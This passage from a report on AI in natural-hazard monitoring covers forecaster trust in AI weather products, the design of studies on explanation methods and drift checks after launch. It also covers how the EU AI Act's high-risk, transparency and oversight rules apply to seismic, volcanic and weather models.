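The published counts for training cover only 14 of the 16 forecasters. On a scale from 0 to 10, first trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were at least 7. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said using a product once or twice would not be enough.

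Almost everything the forecasters read about the product raised their trust, including who had developed it. Cains and colleagues did not show anyone a version with poor results, so their study does not establish whether forecasters would have trusted a bad product less. They also did not show heatmaps, so the study does not test explanation methods.

The interviews suggest when an explanation might be useful. One forecaster noticed that a supercell was predicted in an unexpected place, behind a line of storms, and wanted to see the inputs. Cains and colleagues see this as an opportunity for explanation methods. An explanation could trace the prediction to rotating air in the input, though the forecaster would still have to judge whether a supercell was likely there. Another forecaster wanted to learn in training, before the storm season, how the probabilities were derived, rather than on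 the day of a severe storm. That favours studying explanations before deployment over attaching a heatmap to every live forecast.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines these 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, so the two studies are not independent. The 29 forecasters were tentatively open to AI, and calling a product AI did not make them think less of it. Some cared little about how developers had built a product and more about how accurate its forecasts were and whether it helped them. The last interviews took place in July 2023, before ECMWF or NOAA put their AI weather models into operation, so attitudes may have changed.

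### Whether explanations would improve decisions

Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps made people somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier, but the participants were not judging a hazard model in their own field. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation conflicts with their understanding of the atmosphere.

A study could compare forecasters who see a model's explanations with forecasters who don't, recording their confidence separately from how often they decide correctly. If explanations raised confidence but left the share of correct decisions at 60 per cent, forecasters would probably be less inclined to seek a second opinion when they were wrong.

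The study would also have to be much larger than the interviews. If explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 60 to 75 per cent, researchers would need about 150 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each forecaster could judge several models, but one person's decisions tend to be similar, so they would provide less information than the same number of decisions from different people.

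### What operators have reported checking

ECMWF's published evidence on its AI forecasts includes accuracy scores, measures of activity, studies of individual storms and tests with observations removed. ECMWF presents explanation methods as a promising addition to these and has run a challenge on them in its Code4Earth programme. But it does not describe any explanation that influenced the decision to put AIFS into operation.

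Explanations and ordinary tests overlap, though. Dramsch told ECMWF that colleagues there also study how variables such as humidity and temperature respond to other variables. Withholding observations resembles occlusion, except that ECMWF measured the change in forecast accuracy. Unlike a heatmap of a single forecast, that change shows how much accuracy users would lose if a satellite failed.

Tepp and colleagues compared PhaseNet's picks with those from the Southern California Seismic Network's previous method, and an analyst still reviews the results. The comparison is good evidence for using PhaseNet there because it involves the network's own work and a person can correct mistakes. It would be weaker evidence for using PhaseNet in an automatic warning system, where nobody has time to review a pick.

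Operators may also examine heatmaps without publishing them, so these accounts cannot establish how common the practice is.

### Checks after launch

A model that passed every test at launch can still become unreliable. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, argue that developers cannot completely guarantee trustworthiness or build it entirely into a system. Thorossian distinguishes three changes that can affect a seismic or volcanic model in service:

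- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as new traffic noise near a station, while a given signal still means the same thing.
- Prior shift is a change in how common each kind of event is, as when a swarm of earthquakes begins.
- Concept drift is a change in what a signal means, for example when a different process starts to produce a volcano's tremor.

Software can detect many covariate shifts by comparing the noise level and frequencies of new recordings with those of the training data. Prior shift is harder to interpret, because a sudden rise in detections may come from the volcanic unrest that the observatory is there to find. To recognise concept drift, analysts usually need to label new recordings or compare them with other evidence, such as gas measurements.

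Thorossian also suggests running several trained copies of a model and sending a case to an analyst, or to a conventional detector, when the copies disagree. This could catch many unfamiliar signals. But copies trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer, so an operator should also check some cases where they agree.

Regular sampling is a simple way to do this. Suppose 95 per cent of a picker's detections are normally correct and an analyst checks 100 random detections each week. If the operator investigates whenever at least ten are false, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 35 weeks. If precision falls to 85 per cent, the first week's sample will trigger one about 94 per cent of the time. The analyst would also have to search some of the raw recordings for missed earthquakes, which don't appear among the detections.

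Operators should also retest a model before changing anything that feeds it. ECMWF retested its AI ensemble before upgrading the physics-based system that feeds it. With only a yearly review, a weakened ensemble could have stayed in service for months. A seismic network would have good reason to retest its model before introducing a new recorder or filter.

Explanations might help here too. An operator could save the attributions for a set of typical events at launch and compare them with those for similar events later. A shift towards one station or component would be worth investigating, but the operator would need new labels to tell whether the model had become less accurate.

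### Which monitoring systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in their own right, in fields such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Natural hazard monitoring is not a separate category, so a model that detects earthquakes for a catalogue or monitors a volcano is not high-risk merely because its errors could endanger people.

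A hazard model can still qualify under the infrastructure category, which covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A volcano alarm might well fit that definition, but a volcano observatory operates none of the listed infrastructure.

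The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the infrastructure category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that the authorities have designated as a critical entity. The table applies these conditions, and the rest of Annex III, to invented cases.

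| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phase picker for a national earthquake catalogue | No | Does not help to operate listed infrastructure |
| Eruption alarm at a volcano observatory | No | Same, although its purpose is safety |
| Earthquake detector that shuts off a designated operator's gas supply | Yes | Directly prevents physical harm |
| Weather model that a grid operator uses to forecast electricity demand | No | Supports efficiency, with separate safety systems |
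| Model that decides where to send fire crews first after an earthquake | Yes | Annex III covers emergency dispatch |

The emergency category, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that dispatch first responders or set their priorities. So it could apply to a program that turns a hazard model's output into instructions for fire crews, even if the hazard model alone would not qualify.

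Landslide detectors that only alert a road operator are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm is a safety function. But the guidelines exclude patrol robots in heating plants that can detect a problem but not intervene, and traffic software that provides information without changing the traffic controls. An operator whose staff decide whether to close the road could find support in the guidelines for either classification. The Commission drafted the guidelines before the amending regulation was final.

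The amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. McCann FitzGerald adds that Annex III systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline could matter to a public road authority with an automatic landslide barrier.

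### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Higgs and colleagues write that the Act's transparency duties encourage the use of explanation methods. That is reasonable for high-risk systems, but the duties do not require these methods. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the accuracy that users can expect, the measures used to test it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

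A provider might therefore have to warn that a picker becomes less accurate with a new type of recorder, but Article 13 does not require a heatmap. The instructions must also say what maintenance is needed and how often, so operators have grounds to ask how and when to retest a model.

The rules on human oversight are similar. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system should interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and be able to override it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A convincing heatmap could worsen this bias, so a provider that adds one should test its effect on users.

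The Act's right to an explanation applies after a decision, not before deployment. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems, excluding those for critical infrastructure, can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Someone whose rescue was delayed because a program had ranked their district low might be able to use this right. A useful answer would probably describe the ranking and who approved it, since they would learn very little from a heatmap.

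### International guidance and contracts

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) have worked together on AI for natural disaster management. ECMWF contributed to the ITU focus group on the subject and describes the group's reports as guidelines for the case studies that Dramsch and colleagues discuss. Such guidelines can help a weather service decide what to test, but they do not require it to explain a model before using it, and ECMWF mentions no ITU or WMO rule that does. Monique Kuglitsch of Fraunhofer HHI, who chairs the group's successor initiative, spoke to ECMWF of "laying the groundwork" for international standards.

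Where the law doesn't require explanation checks, the demand for them has to come from others, such as the paying users and funding agencies in Dramsch and colleagues' survey. Contracts are therefore a realistic place to start. McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure operators could already use procurement documents to require suppliers to meet the high-risk rules.

An observatory buying a picker could run its own checks, but it would need to agree on the terms for them before signing the contract. Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM require access to the network's internal calculations, which a supplier may keep secret. If the supplier provides only the finished program, the observatory can still blank out components, shift the recording window or add noise and see how the picks change. A contract that allows only a few test runs, or forbids publishing the results, would make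 even those checks difficult.
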